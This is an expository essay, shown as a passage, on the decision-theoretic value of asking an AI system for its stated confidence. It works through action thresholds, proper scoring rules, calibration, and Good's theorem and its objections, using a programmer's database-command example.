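# The expected value of asking an AI system for its confidence before acting

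## The decision, the question put to the AI, and the scoring rule

When an AI system answers a question or makes a forecast, a user can also ask for its stated confidence, or stated credence, which is the probability it gives that its answer is right or that an event will happen. Someone about to act on the answer may want this number first. Decision theory defines the value of such information as how much better a person does, on average, when the decision can depend on it. Decision analysts worked out the general theory in the 1960s. It applies to a language model's "90% sure" just as it does to a test drilling or a second medical opinion, though the user may not know how good the source is.

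### The choice and its threshold

Suppose an AI system writes a database command for a programmer. Running it saves her an hour if it is right, but she spends four hours repairing the damage if it is wrong. She can also do the job herself, which leaves her where she started. In general, acting on the answer gains 1 if the answer is right and loses λ if it is wrong, and declining to act yields 0. In this example, λ is 4.

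If the answer is right with probability p, acting has an expected payoff of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

The expected payoff from acting is positive exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is the action threshold, t. A loss equal to the gain puts the threshold at 0.5, a loss of 4 puts it at 0.8, and a loss of 99 puts it at 0.99. The payoff can also be written as (1 + λ)(p − t), which is often more convenient because it shows that the expected gain or loss from acting grows with the distance between p and t. An error about p therefore does harm only when it puts the user on the wrong side of the threshold.

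Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used exactly these payoffs to test whether language models know when to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to work that Chow published in 1970. Other papers score the same decision on different scales. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, much as exams with negative marking do. (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one. Moon's prompts give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. All these scales lead to the same decisions. For example, dividing the programmer's payoffs by five gives 0.2, −0.8 and 0, and adding 0.8 to each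 gives 1, 0 and 0.8, which is Moon's scale with t = 0.8. Ordinary accuracy grading is the special case λ = 0, where the threshold is zero and a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, criticize most benchmarks for this.

In these tests the model itself decides whether to answer, and models have applied thresholds badly. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no change in how often models abstained. Moon tested twelve checkpoints of small open models at a threshold of 0.75 and raised mean abstention from 20% to 91% by adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models responded to the wording but hardly at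 all to the stakes. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a policy of never answering. A user can avoid relying on the model to apply the threshold by asking for its confidence and applying the threshold herself.

### A standard example

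Suppose the AI system is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind, and λ is still 4, which makes the threshold 0.8. Acting without knowing the system's confidence is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Declining is worth 0, so a user who can't ask for it should decline.

Now let the user ask. In 60% of cases the system gives a high number, and 90% of those answers are right. In the other 40% it gives a low number, and 40% of those answers are right. (Together they make up the original 70%, since 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.)

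| | Share of cases | Answers right | Payoff from acting | Better choice | Contribution to expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High number | 60% | 90% | 0.5 | Act | 0.30 |
| Low number | 40% | 40% | −2.0 | Decline | 0 |
| No number | 100% | 70% | −0.5 | Decline | 0 |

If the user acts only when the AI gives the high number, they earn 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 per case. Without asking, they would earn nothing, so the question is worth 0.30 per case.

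More generally, the value of asking is the expected payoff when the user may respond to the stated confidence, minus the expected payoff when deciding without it, before any cost of asking. Write P(s) for how often the system states the number s, p(s) for the share of answers that are right when it does, and a(s) for the user's policy, which is 1 if she acts on s and 0 if she declines. Then

value of asking = Σ P(s) · a(s) · (1 + λ)(p(s) − t) − max{0, (1 + λ)(p − t)}.

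The sum runs over all the numbers the system might state, and the last term is the better of the two choices available without asking. A user who knows every p(s) will act exactly when p(s) is above t, and by a theorem that holds under certain conditions, the value for her cannot be negative. It can be negative for a user who follows a different policy. If asking takes time, incurs fees or slows the system, she subtracts that loss at the end. In the example, she should accept a loss of up to 0.30.

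The subtraction is easy to get wrong in practice because the natural alternative to compare against is often the wrong one. Wang and colleagues gave ten models of the 2025 generation the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic problems) and used an external rule to apply the action threshold to each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, this rule did better than the models' own decisions for all ten, but the average payoff was still negative for every model, and a user who declined every question would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence was far too high on that exam. Using it had negative value by the definition above, even though it was a large improvement on letting the models decide for themselves.

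A user with perfect information, meaning she always knew whether the AI's answer was right, would act in the 70% of cases where it was and decline in the rest, for a payoff of 0.70. Asking the AI for its confidence yields 0.30. The shortfall of 0.40 has two sources. The user acts on wrong answers in 6% of cases, losing 0.24, and declines right ones in 16%, forgoing 0.16. Knowing the right answer in every case would raise the payoff above 0.70, but a confidence number can't tell the user what the right answer is when the AI's answer is wrong.

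For the same AI system, the value of asking also depends a good deal on λ, which sets the threshold. If λ is below 2/3 (a threshold under 0.4), the user would act on either number, and if λ is above 9 (a threshold over 0.9), she would act on neither. Asking is worth nothing in both cases, although the numbers are as good as before. Between these values of λ, the value of asking rises to a peak of 0.40 at λ = 7/3, where the threshold is 0.7 and the blind user is indifferent between acting and declining. It falls to 0.30 at λ = 4.

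### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

The AI answers both "How sure are you of your answer?" and "How likely is the supplier to deliver by Friday?" with a percentage. The calculation for deciding whether to act is the same in both cases, but the questions differ in ways that matter later.

A low number means something different in a forecast than in a system's rating of its own answer. If the system gives a 10% chance of delivery, the goods probably won't come and the user can order elsewhere, but if it gives 10% confidence in its answer to an open question, she has a probably wrong answer and no replacement. Someone can often check a factual answer the same day, whereas checking a forecast has to wait for the event. A system that rates its own answers also chooses both the answer and the number. A forecaster of deliveries can't improve its record by picking an easier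 supplier, but a system that rates its own answers could, in principle, look well calibrated by giving answers that are almost certain to be wrong and rating them near 0%.

The first question can also be asked in more than one way. Moon distinguishes three signals: the confidence a model states in a second turn; P(True), from a fresh chat that asks whether a given answer is correct; and P(IK), from asking the model whether it knows the answer before any answer is given. Moon reads P(True) and P(IK) from the probabilities the model assigns to the reply options, and adjusts each against questions with known answers before treating it as a probability of being correct.

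### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if stating her real belief gives a forecaster the best possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use this definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. McCarthy gave the first general characterisation of such rules in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and by the 1970s meteorologists, economists and psychologists were applying them.

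The two most common ones are the Brier score, which charges the squared distance between the stated number and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and the logarithmic score, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Take a system that believes its answer is right with probability 0.7 and consider what it should state. If it states q, its expected Brier penalty is

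0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is smallest at q = 0.7. Its expected logarithmic penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, so again q = 0.7. A rule that charged the plain distance between number and outcome might seem just as reasonable, but its expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling all the way to q = 1. It rewards a system that is 70% sure for claiming certainty.

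| Stated number, with a real belief of 0.7 | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Plain distance (improper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Gneiting and Raftery describe two uses of scoring rules, evaluating forecasts and eliciting honest ones, and both apply when a user asks an AI system for its confidence.

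As evaluation, a proper score measures what the numbers are worth to people who act on them. The act-or-decline payoff is itself a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one, because any statement on the correct side of the threshold earns the same. Moon cites a result of Schervish from 1989 that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold payoffs. For the Brier score the derivation is short. Use the scale on which a right answer pays 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let each user act whenever the stated q exceeds her own t. She then receives y − t. Averaged over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the payoff is

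∫₀^q (y − t) dt = yq − q²/2 = ½[y − (y − q)²],

or half of the difference between correctness and the Brier penalty. In the standard example, a system that always said 70% would have a Brier penalty of 0.21, and one that said 90% and 40% for its high and low numbers would have 0.15. The improvement of 0.06 is worth 0.03 to the average user. The user with the threshold of 0.8 gains 0.06 on this scale (the 0.30 from before, divided by five), and a user with a threshold of 0.95 gains nothing. A good Brier score is thus a statement about a whole population of users, and a particular user can do much better or worse than it suggests.

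A scoring rule used to elicit confidence can also serve as a training reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Under this reward, a model can't gain by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty doesn't guarantee this, because an answer with even odds earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the model was right 62.1% of the time, against 63.0%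 after training on correctness alone, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, against 0.37.

*ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar property for a Brier score on the tokens in which a model writes its confidence, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes several other schemes built on the Brier or the logarithmic score. Under all of these schemes, a system does best on average by reporting the confidence it actually has. They can't give the system knowledge it lacks, and some other rewards in this family don't ensure honest reporting.

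### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so 80% of the cases given 80% confidence turn out right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* takes the strict version from Dawid's 1982 work on weather forecasters, who are calibrated if, for every probability they state, it rains on about that share of the days they state it. A perfectly calibrated system can still be useless if its confidence isn't informative. Informativeness is how well the stated numbers separate right cases from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

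In the standard example, an adviser that says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes one case from another. Because 70% is below the user's threshold of 0.8, she always declines and gains nothing by asking. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about climatological forecasts, which repeat the historical average for the date and are calibrated by construction.

Suppose the adviser instead says 99% when it has a 90% chance of being right, and 85% when it has a 40% chance. It is now badly calibrated, but it separates the cases exactly as well as the system in the table above. A user who has tracked how often the adviser is right at each number will act on 99%, decline on 85%, and get the full 0.30. Both numbers are above 0.8, so a user who takes them at face value will act every time and average −0.5, which is worse than if she had never asked.

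An adviser's reliability depends on both properties, though meteorologists often use the word for calibration alone. Real systems can do well on one and badly on the other. Damani and colleagues compared several ways of attaching confidence to the same model's answers on HotpotQA. The average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%, but it missed the true frequencies by 0.36 on average. A simple linear classifier applied to the model's internal state missed by only 0.10, but ranked the answers correctly just 55% of the time. A user with a record of past answers would probably do better with the average word probability, even though the classifier is much better calibrated.

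## The view that a free answer never lowers expected value

Bayesian decision theorists hold that a user should always ask an AI system for its confidence when asking is free, because on average the answer can't leave her worse off. They rely on a theorem that Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954 and I. J. Good proved again in a short note in 1967. Ahmed and Salow write in *Don't Look Now* that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to make new observations. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea to two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

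### The reply as evidence

The Bayesian user treats the reply as a fact about the system, such as that it reported 98% confidence. She then works out the probability that the answer is right, given that fact. She doesn't adopt 98% as her own probability, just as someone who knows their thermometer reads two degrees high doesn't take its reading as the temperature.

Suppose 98% is the high number in the standard example. The system gives it with 54 of every 70 right answers (77%) and 6 of every 30 wrong ones (20%). Before asking, the user puts the odds of a right answer at 7 to 3. The reply "98%" is 3.86 times as common with right answers as with wrong ones, so it raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The low number is 0.29 times as common with right answers as with wrong ones, so it lowers the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. This calculation does not use the figure 98, so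 if the system said "60%" in exactly the same cases, the user would still arrive at 90%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster whose 0.4 "actually means" 0.2, as its users will discover once they have seen enough outcomes.

The user needs some opinion about how the system's statements relate to the truth, but it needn't be a high opinion. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a bet of one dollar at even odds on a horse. Before betting, the punter can listen to a tipster for free. She thinks the horse wins with probability x if the tipster forecasts a win and y if he forecasts a loss. Listening is worth

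P(forecast win) · max{2x − 1, 0} + P(forecast loss) · max{2y − 1, 0},

which is never less than the value of betting blind or of staying out. The formula doesn't require x to be larger than y. A tipster who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right, because the punter can do the opposite of what he suggests. His tips are worthless only if x and y lie on the same side of one half.

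### The proof and its conditions

Suppose a user must choose between acting and declining, and let X(s) = (1 + λ)(p(s) − t) be the expected payoff from acting after the system has stated s. The user's expected payoff is max{0, Σ P(s)X(s)} without asking and Σ P(s) max{0, X(s)} with asking. Each term max{0, X(s)} is at least as large as both X(s) and 0, so the second sum is at least as large as both Σ P(s)X(s) and 0, and therefore at least as large as the expected payoff without asking.

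The same proof works with any number of options. After every possible reply, the user can still do whatever she would have done without asking, and she switches only when another option has become better. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set its tax regime state by state. If it cares only about total income, it can't do worse than with the best uniform regime, because it can apply that regime everywhere. Asking and not asking have the same expected value when one option is best after every reply, so asking raises expected value only if some reply might change the decision.

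The theorem concerns the user's average result, as she estimates it before asking. In the standard example, a high confidence number leads her to act on a wrong answer in 6% of cases, and she loses 4 each time, which she would have avoided by not asking. She accepts these losses because she gains 1 in another 54% of cases.

Among other things, the proof assumes that the question is free in every sense, including time and missed opportunities, and that asking it doesn't change the stakes or the options. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. After Abbott repeatedly asks whether it is dry, Costello assures him that it is, because he lit it earlier to make sure, which used it up. An AI system would violate the same assumption if it swapped a right answer for a wrong one whenever a user asked how sure it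 was.

The result also requires the user to update by conditioning on the reply, to then choose the option with the highest expected payoff, and to be certain in advance that she will do both. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who is harmed by more information because he draws the correct conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option available.

The theorem also depends on what "expected payoff" means. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if her test predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the money is there. He would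 refuse a free look inside first, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. This problem doesn't arise for the programmer, because her decision to run a command is no evidence about whether the command is correct.

### How the value changes with the stakes

If the user's options are to act or to decline, the standard example gives these results:

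| λ | Threshold | Without asking | After asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/3 | Up to 0.4 | Act | Act on either number | 0 |
| 2/3 to 7/3 | 0.4 to 0.7 | Act | Act on the high number only | 0.24λ − 0.16 |
| 7/3 to 9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Decline | Act on the high number only | 0.54 − 0.06λ |
| 9 and above | 0.9 and above | Decline | Decline on either number | 0 |

The formulas follow from the cases in which the reply changes what the user does. When λ is between 2/3 and 7/3, she would act on every answer if she couldn't ask. If she can ask, she declines the 40% of answers that come with the low number, and each time this saves her 0.6λ − 0.4 on average. The average gain from asking is therefore 0.24λ − 0.16, which grows with λ because the mistakes she avoids become more harmful. When λ is between 7/3 and 9, she would decline every answer without asking. If she can ask, she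 acts on the 60% of answers that come with the high number, each worth 0.9 − 0.1λ on average. The average gain is then 0.54 − 0.06λ, which shrinks as λ rises because the mistakes she still makes become more harmful.

The two lines meet at the peak of 0.40, where the threshold equals the user's prior probability of 0.7 and her default switches from acting to declining. The value of asking is largest at this switch for any adviser, because it can only rise with λ while her default is to act and can only fall once her default is to decline.

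At extreme values of λ, no reply can change her decision. With λ = 99, she needs a probability above 0.99, but this system's replies can raise her probability to at most 0.9.

### When the user can check the answer

Many users have a third option. The programmer might test the command on a copy of the database, which lowers her payoff by k and reveals whether the command is right. She then runs the command only if it is right, so testing a command that has probability p of being right is worth p − k. With λ still at 4, her expected value without asking is 0.7 − k if she tests every command, or 0 if k is above 0.7 and she declines.

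After a high number, running the command untested is worth 0.5 and testing it is worth 0.9 − k. After a low number, declining is worth 0 and testing is worth 0.4 − k. If k is below 0.4, testing is better in both cases, so she tests every command whatever number the system gives, and asking is worth nothing. When k is between 0.4 and 0.7, she would test everything if she couldn't ask. If she can ask, she runs the commands with high numbers untested, declines the rest and earns 0.30, an improvement of k − 0.4. When k is above 0.7, she never tests, and the value of asking returns to 0.30.

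The programmer gained an hour from a correct command, so asking is worth nothing to her if the test takes 24 minutes or less. If the test takes half an hour, asking is worth six minutes, and if it takes 42 minutes or more, asking is worth the full 18 minutes.

The two cutoffs coincide at 0.4 only because λ is 4. If λ is 6, testing is worthwhile up to k = 0.6 after a high number, but still only up to k = 0.4 after a low one. At k = 0.5, the user tests the commands with high numbers and drops the others. Compared with testing everything, she saves 0.20 in testing costs and loses 0.16 in value from the correct commands she drops. Asking is therefore worth 0.04, because the reply shows her which commands aren't worth testing.

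Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The stated confidence and the test are substitutes for the programmer. At λ = 4, a free test is worth 0.70 to her if she hasn't asked for the confidence and only 0.40 if she has. Other pieces of information are complements, which means each is worth more to someone who already has the other. In one of Chen and Waggoner's examples, someone has to predict whether two random bits differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer. A stated number and a record of how often such numbers have proved right are probably complements for many users.

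### Decisions and scoring rules

Let G(q) be the payoff a user can expect if she holds probability q and chooses her best option. For the programmer without a test, with λ = 4, this is

G(q) = max{0, 5q − 4}.

Without a test, G(q) = max{0, 5q − 4} is flat up to the threshold of 0.8 and then climbs to 1. Adding a test that lowers the payoff by 0.5 changes the function to G(q) = max{0, q − 0.5, 5q − 4}, and testing is best for q between 0.5 and 0.875. Every decision problem about a yes-or-no matter has a function of this kind, and it is always convex because at each q it equals the highest of several straight lines.

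Chen and Waggoner give a short second proof of the theorem using convexity. Asking replaces the user's 0.7 with either 0.9 or 0.4, which average to 0.7 when weighted by how often each occurs. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is at least as large as its value at their average. The value of asking is the difference between these two quantities, which is again 0.30 for the programmer.

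Chen and Waggoner also prove that every decision problem is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. To turn a decision problem into a scoring rule, the user states a probability, someone else chooses the best option for that probability, and the user receives the payoff. She can't gain by misstating her belief, because she would get an option suited to a belief she doesn't hold. For the programmer, this rule pays 1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one if she states more than 0.8, and otherwise pays nothing. Conversely, a scoring rule is a decision problem in which the options are the numbers one might state. Any convex G also yields a proper rule that pays G(q) + G′(q)(y − q) when someone states q, where G′ is the slope of G and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Above the programmer's threshold the slope is 5, so the formula gives (5q − 4) + 5(1 − q) = 1 for a right answer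 and (5q − 4) − 5q = −4 for a wrong one, which are her original payoffs.

For someone whose only task is to state a good probability, the value of asking is therefore the amount by which she can expect her uncertainty to fall. Her uncertainty is measured by her expected penalty when she states her belief q, which is q(1 − q) under the Brier rule and the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), under the logarithmic rule. In the standard example, the expected fall is 0.06 on the Brier measure, the same as before. On the logarithmic measure, her uncertainty falls from 0.611 to an expected 0.464, a gain of 0.147 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms).

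A particular reply can still raise her uncertainty. A low number moves her probability from 70% to 40%, which is closer to even odds, so the Brier measure rises to 0.24 and the entropy to 0.673. The low number is still useful because, at λ = 1, it is the only reply that changes what she does.

The link between scores and payoffs is closer than a general equivalence, because proper scoring rules are mixtures of act-or-decline payoffs. Schervish showed this in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), as part of a single method for comparing forecasters. The result has technical conditions, but they don't matter in practice, according to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the converse, that any such mixture with non-negative weights is a proper score.

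The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the average user's gain is the area under a graph of the value of asking against the threshold t. With payoffs of 1 − t and −t, the value of asking is 0.4(t − 0.4) for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6(0.9 − t) from 0.7 to 0.9. The graph is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.12, so its area is 0.03, half of the improvement in the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) has the same factor of one half, while *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the loss at each threshold so that the average equals the Brier score itself.

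The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)). Applying these weights to the same triangle gives 0.147, as it should. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so decisions with very lopsided stakes count for much more than they do in the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this as giving more weight to rare, high-consequence decisions. Neither score's weights necessarily match the stakes that real users face. *Weighted Brier Score* proposes choosing weights that reflect what one knows about the relevant thresholds, which in that paper are those for clinical decisions.

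### When one adviser is better for every user

Averages over thresholds can hide large differences between users. A second system, B, is also right 70% of the time. In 20% of cases it reports low confidence, and those answers are always wrong. In the other 80% it reports high confidence, and 87.5% of those answers are right.

| | Standard system | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Brier penalty | 0.06 | 0.12 |
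| Fall in logarithmic penalty | 0.147 | 0.309 |
| Value of asking at λ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Value of asking at λ = 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Value of asking at λ = 7 | 0.12 | 0 |

System B is about twice as good as the standard system on both scores, but the programmer, with λ = 4, has no reason to prefer it. At λ = 7, B's confidence is worth nothing, while the standard system's is still worth 0.12. B is excellent at identifying answers that are very likely wrong, which helps people who would otherwise act on every answer. But it is slightly worse than the standard system at identifying the very safe answers that people with a lot to lose need.

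David Blackwell proved in 1951 exactly when such conflicts can't arise. One adviser is at least as good as another for every user, whatever her options and payoffs, if and only if the second adviser is a garbling of the first. This means that someone could reproduce the second adviser's statements by adding random noise that doesn't depend on the truth to the first adviser's statements. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives the example of two weather forecasters, one 90% reliable and the other 80% reliable. If someone passes on each of the better forecaster's predictions with probability 7/8 and reverses it otherwise, the result is right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. A user with the better forecast could therefore do anything she could do with the worse one.

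If the same operation is applied to the standard system, so that noise swaps the high and low numbers in one case out of ten, about 87% of answers are right after a high number and 47% after a low one. The value of asking at λ = 4 falls from 0.30 to 0.19, and no user, whatever her stakes, does better than she did before the noise.

Blackwell's partial ordering leaves most pairs of advisers unranked, including the standard system and system B, since neither is a garbling of the other. When the question is whether an answer is right, two advisers can be compared by plotting the value of asking each one against the threshold. An adviser is better for everybody if its curve is never below the other's and is somewhere above it. Checking single thresholds is enough because, by Schervish's result, all other decisions about a yes-or-no matter are combinations of single-threshold decisions.

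Blackwell's ordering compares advisers by how informative they are. Calibration does not affect the comparison, because a user can undo any change that only relabels the confidence numbers. Rounding can affect it, because a system that reports only "high" or "low" may merge confidence levels with different accuracy rates, and the user cannot recover the distinction. Rounding is therefore a garbling, which can lower the value of asking or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

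### Objections to the conditions

Good's proof is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its conditions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. The condition most likely to fail in practice may be the user's certainty that she will update by conditioning. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* drops this condition and shows that someone who is unsure how she will respond to free and relevant information can be rationally required to refuse it. For instance, a user should not ask the adviser from the previous section, who says 99% and 85%, if she thinks there is more than a 3/8 chance that she will take the numbers literally.

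The proof also assumes that the user learns for certain what the system said. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxed this condition and found that the theorem still holds. Probability kinematics is Jeffrey's rule for experiences that make something more probable without making it certain. Suppose the AI system replies in vague words, and the user can be only 90% sure whether they mean the high or the low number. When she leans towards the high one, her probability that the answer is right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, which is still above the threshold of 0.8. She leans that way in 62.5% of cases, and asking is worth about 0.16, which is roughly half the value of a clear reply but still positive.

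Skyrms points out that Graves's extension requires the user to expect her own later beliefs to be calibrated. Her current probability for a claim, given that she will end up 85% sure of it, must also be 85%. How she arrives at the later belief doesn't matter.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which free information lowers expected value. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can judge the direction only to within one position, so if the hand points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, she considers odd and even equally likely, so she buys neither bet. If she looks and the hand points at 53, two of the three possibilities are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident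 that the number is even and buys the wrong bet. The same happens at every position. She can foresee that she will lose 60 cents if she looks, so she shouldn't look.

This counterexample drops the condition that the things she might learn exclude one another. With the hand at 52 she would have learned "51, 52 or 53", which overlaps with what she learns at 53, and she can't tell which piece of evidence she has. Her later confidence that the number is odd averages one half, as her present confidence requires, but it is below one half whenever the number is odd and above one half whenever it is even. Critics reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to have refuted this, only that it is too doubtful to support a claim that is supposed to be a platitude. The example also requires her to give each neighbouring position more than 25% after the glance.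 If she gave 80% to the true position and 10% to each neighbour, she would profit from looking.

The clock example seems to be a weak objection to asking for a typed percentage, because the user can read "98%" on her screen and knows that it excludes "75%". The objection is stronger when she judges the system's confidence by how assured its prose sounds, because she might be systematically wrong about which impression she received.

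Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample drops the independence axiom. Roughly, this axiom requires that if two options give the same result in some event, changing that result in both doesn't change which option a person prefers. Someone draws a whole number from 1 to 100. In the first choice, people can have $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11, or $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. Most prefer the $5 million gamble. In the second choice, both options also pay $1 million if the number is above 11. The second option now pays $1 million for certain, and most people switch to it. This switch, known as the Allais paradox, violates expected-utility theory. Suppose these people can first learn, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay the same and the information is useless. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so in at least one of them people must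 become willing to take the option they now reject. In that choice, by their present preferences, looking first can hurt them and can't help them.

The standard example contains a similar case. Ye discusses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person starts from the worst outcome and weights each improvement on it by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Let r(p) = p² and λ = 4. After a high number, acting is worth −4 + 5 × 0.9² = 0.05 to this user, so she would act. Before she asks, however, the plan of asking and then acting on high numbers gives her a 0.06 probability of losing 4, a 0.40 probability of getting 0 and a 0.54 probability of gaining 1. She values this plan at −4 + 4 × 0.94² + 0.54² = −0.17, and declining without asking at 0. She should therefore refuse to hear the number, because she knows she would act on it if it were high. The objection is serious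 for a single large decision, but it matters much less to a programmer who issues hundreds of commands a month, since her gains and losses will largely average out.

Outside these examples, the theorem also fails for users with imprecise probabilities, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*.

Ahmed and Salow replace Good's theorem with a weaker principle, Conditionality, on which one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. The user can do this without learning the answer herself, for example by writing a script that runs a command if the stated confidence is 98% and deletes it otherwise. She could also write a script that always runs the command or one that always deletes it, so having the choice of scripts can't make her worse off by her present standards. This argument requires only that she can rank her options consistently, and it holds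 for both the Allais preferences and the clock.

Ye thinks Conditionality is on the right track but too weak. Deciding immediately also makes one's act depend on the answer to a question, though a trivial one, so the principle gives no reason to wait for real evidence. Ye's alternative drops the independence axiom and the assumption that people can always tell what their evidence is, and adds a requirement of resoluteness. If someone is certain to follow the plan that looks best before the evidence comes in, she should prefer a more informative source, in Blackwell's sense, to a less informative one. This holds even if she isn't sure she will update her beliefs rationally.

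If the cautious user above were resolute, she would ask and then decline regardless of the answer, so asking would be worth 0 to her rather than −0.17. Resoluteness can even make betting in the clock example profitable. Ye considers a version with four positions in which a person correctly identifies her evidence 80% of the time. She loses 40 cents on average if she bets as her updated beliefs suggest, but gains 20 cents on average if she commits to betting the other way.

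Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should be resolute, and Ye takes no side. Maher and Seidenfeld hold that earlier plans are irrelevant to what one should do now, and the main argument for their view is that a resolute person sometimes has to act against her current preferences. Gauthier and McClennen reply that a rational person treats all her future choices as a single problem and sticks to the solution. A user can avoid the conflict by using the kind of script Conditionality recommends, as long as she can't override it when the AI reports its confidence.

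## The view that a calibrated number can be used as it stands

The user in Good's theorem works out for herself what a reply of "98%" means. Most people who ask an AI system for its confidence can't do this. They have no record of its past answers and little idea of how its developers trained it, so they act as if the stated number were the true probability. Computer scientists who study calibration usually start from this kind of user, and they conclude that the provider should make the number fit to act on before she sees it.

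Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, argue for this view using the example of a company that sells skin disease predictions to hospitals. The hospitals offer different treatments, so the same mistake does more harm at some than at others, and the harm at one hospital changes when a new treatment arrives. The company trained its model on a loss function that probably doesn't match any hospital's. Many hospitals also never learn their patients' outcomes, so they can't correct the predictions from experience. If the predictions are calibrated, each hospital can apply its own threshold to them without knowing anything else about the model.

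### The best policy that uses only the number

Suppose the stated confidence is calibrated, so that a share s of the answers given confidence s turn out right. A policy a(s) that depends only on the number (1 for acting, 0 for declining) then has an expected payoff of

Σ P(s) · a(s) · (1 + λ)(s − t).

The user's choice at one number doesn't affect the terms for the other numbers, so she can maximise each term separately. She does best by acting when s is above t and declining when it is below, which is what a face-value user does. She can't do better on average by demanding 90% out of caution when her threshold is 80%, or by reinterpreting the scale in any other way. So asking a calibrated system never has negative value for her, though it may have no value.

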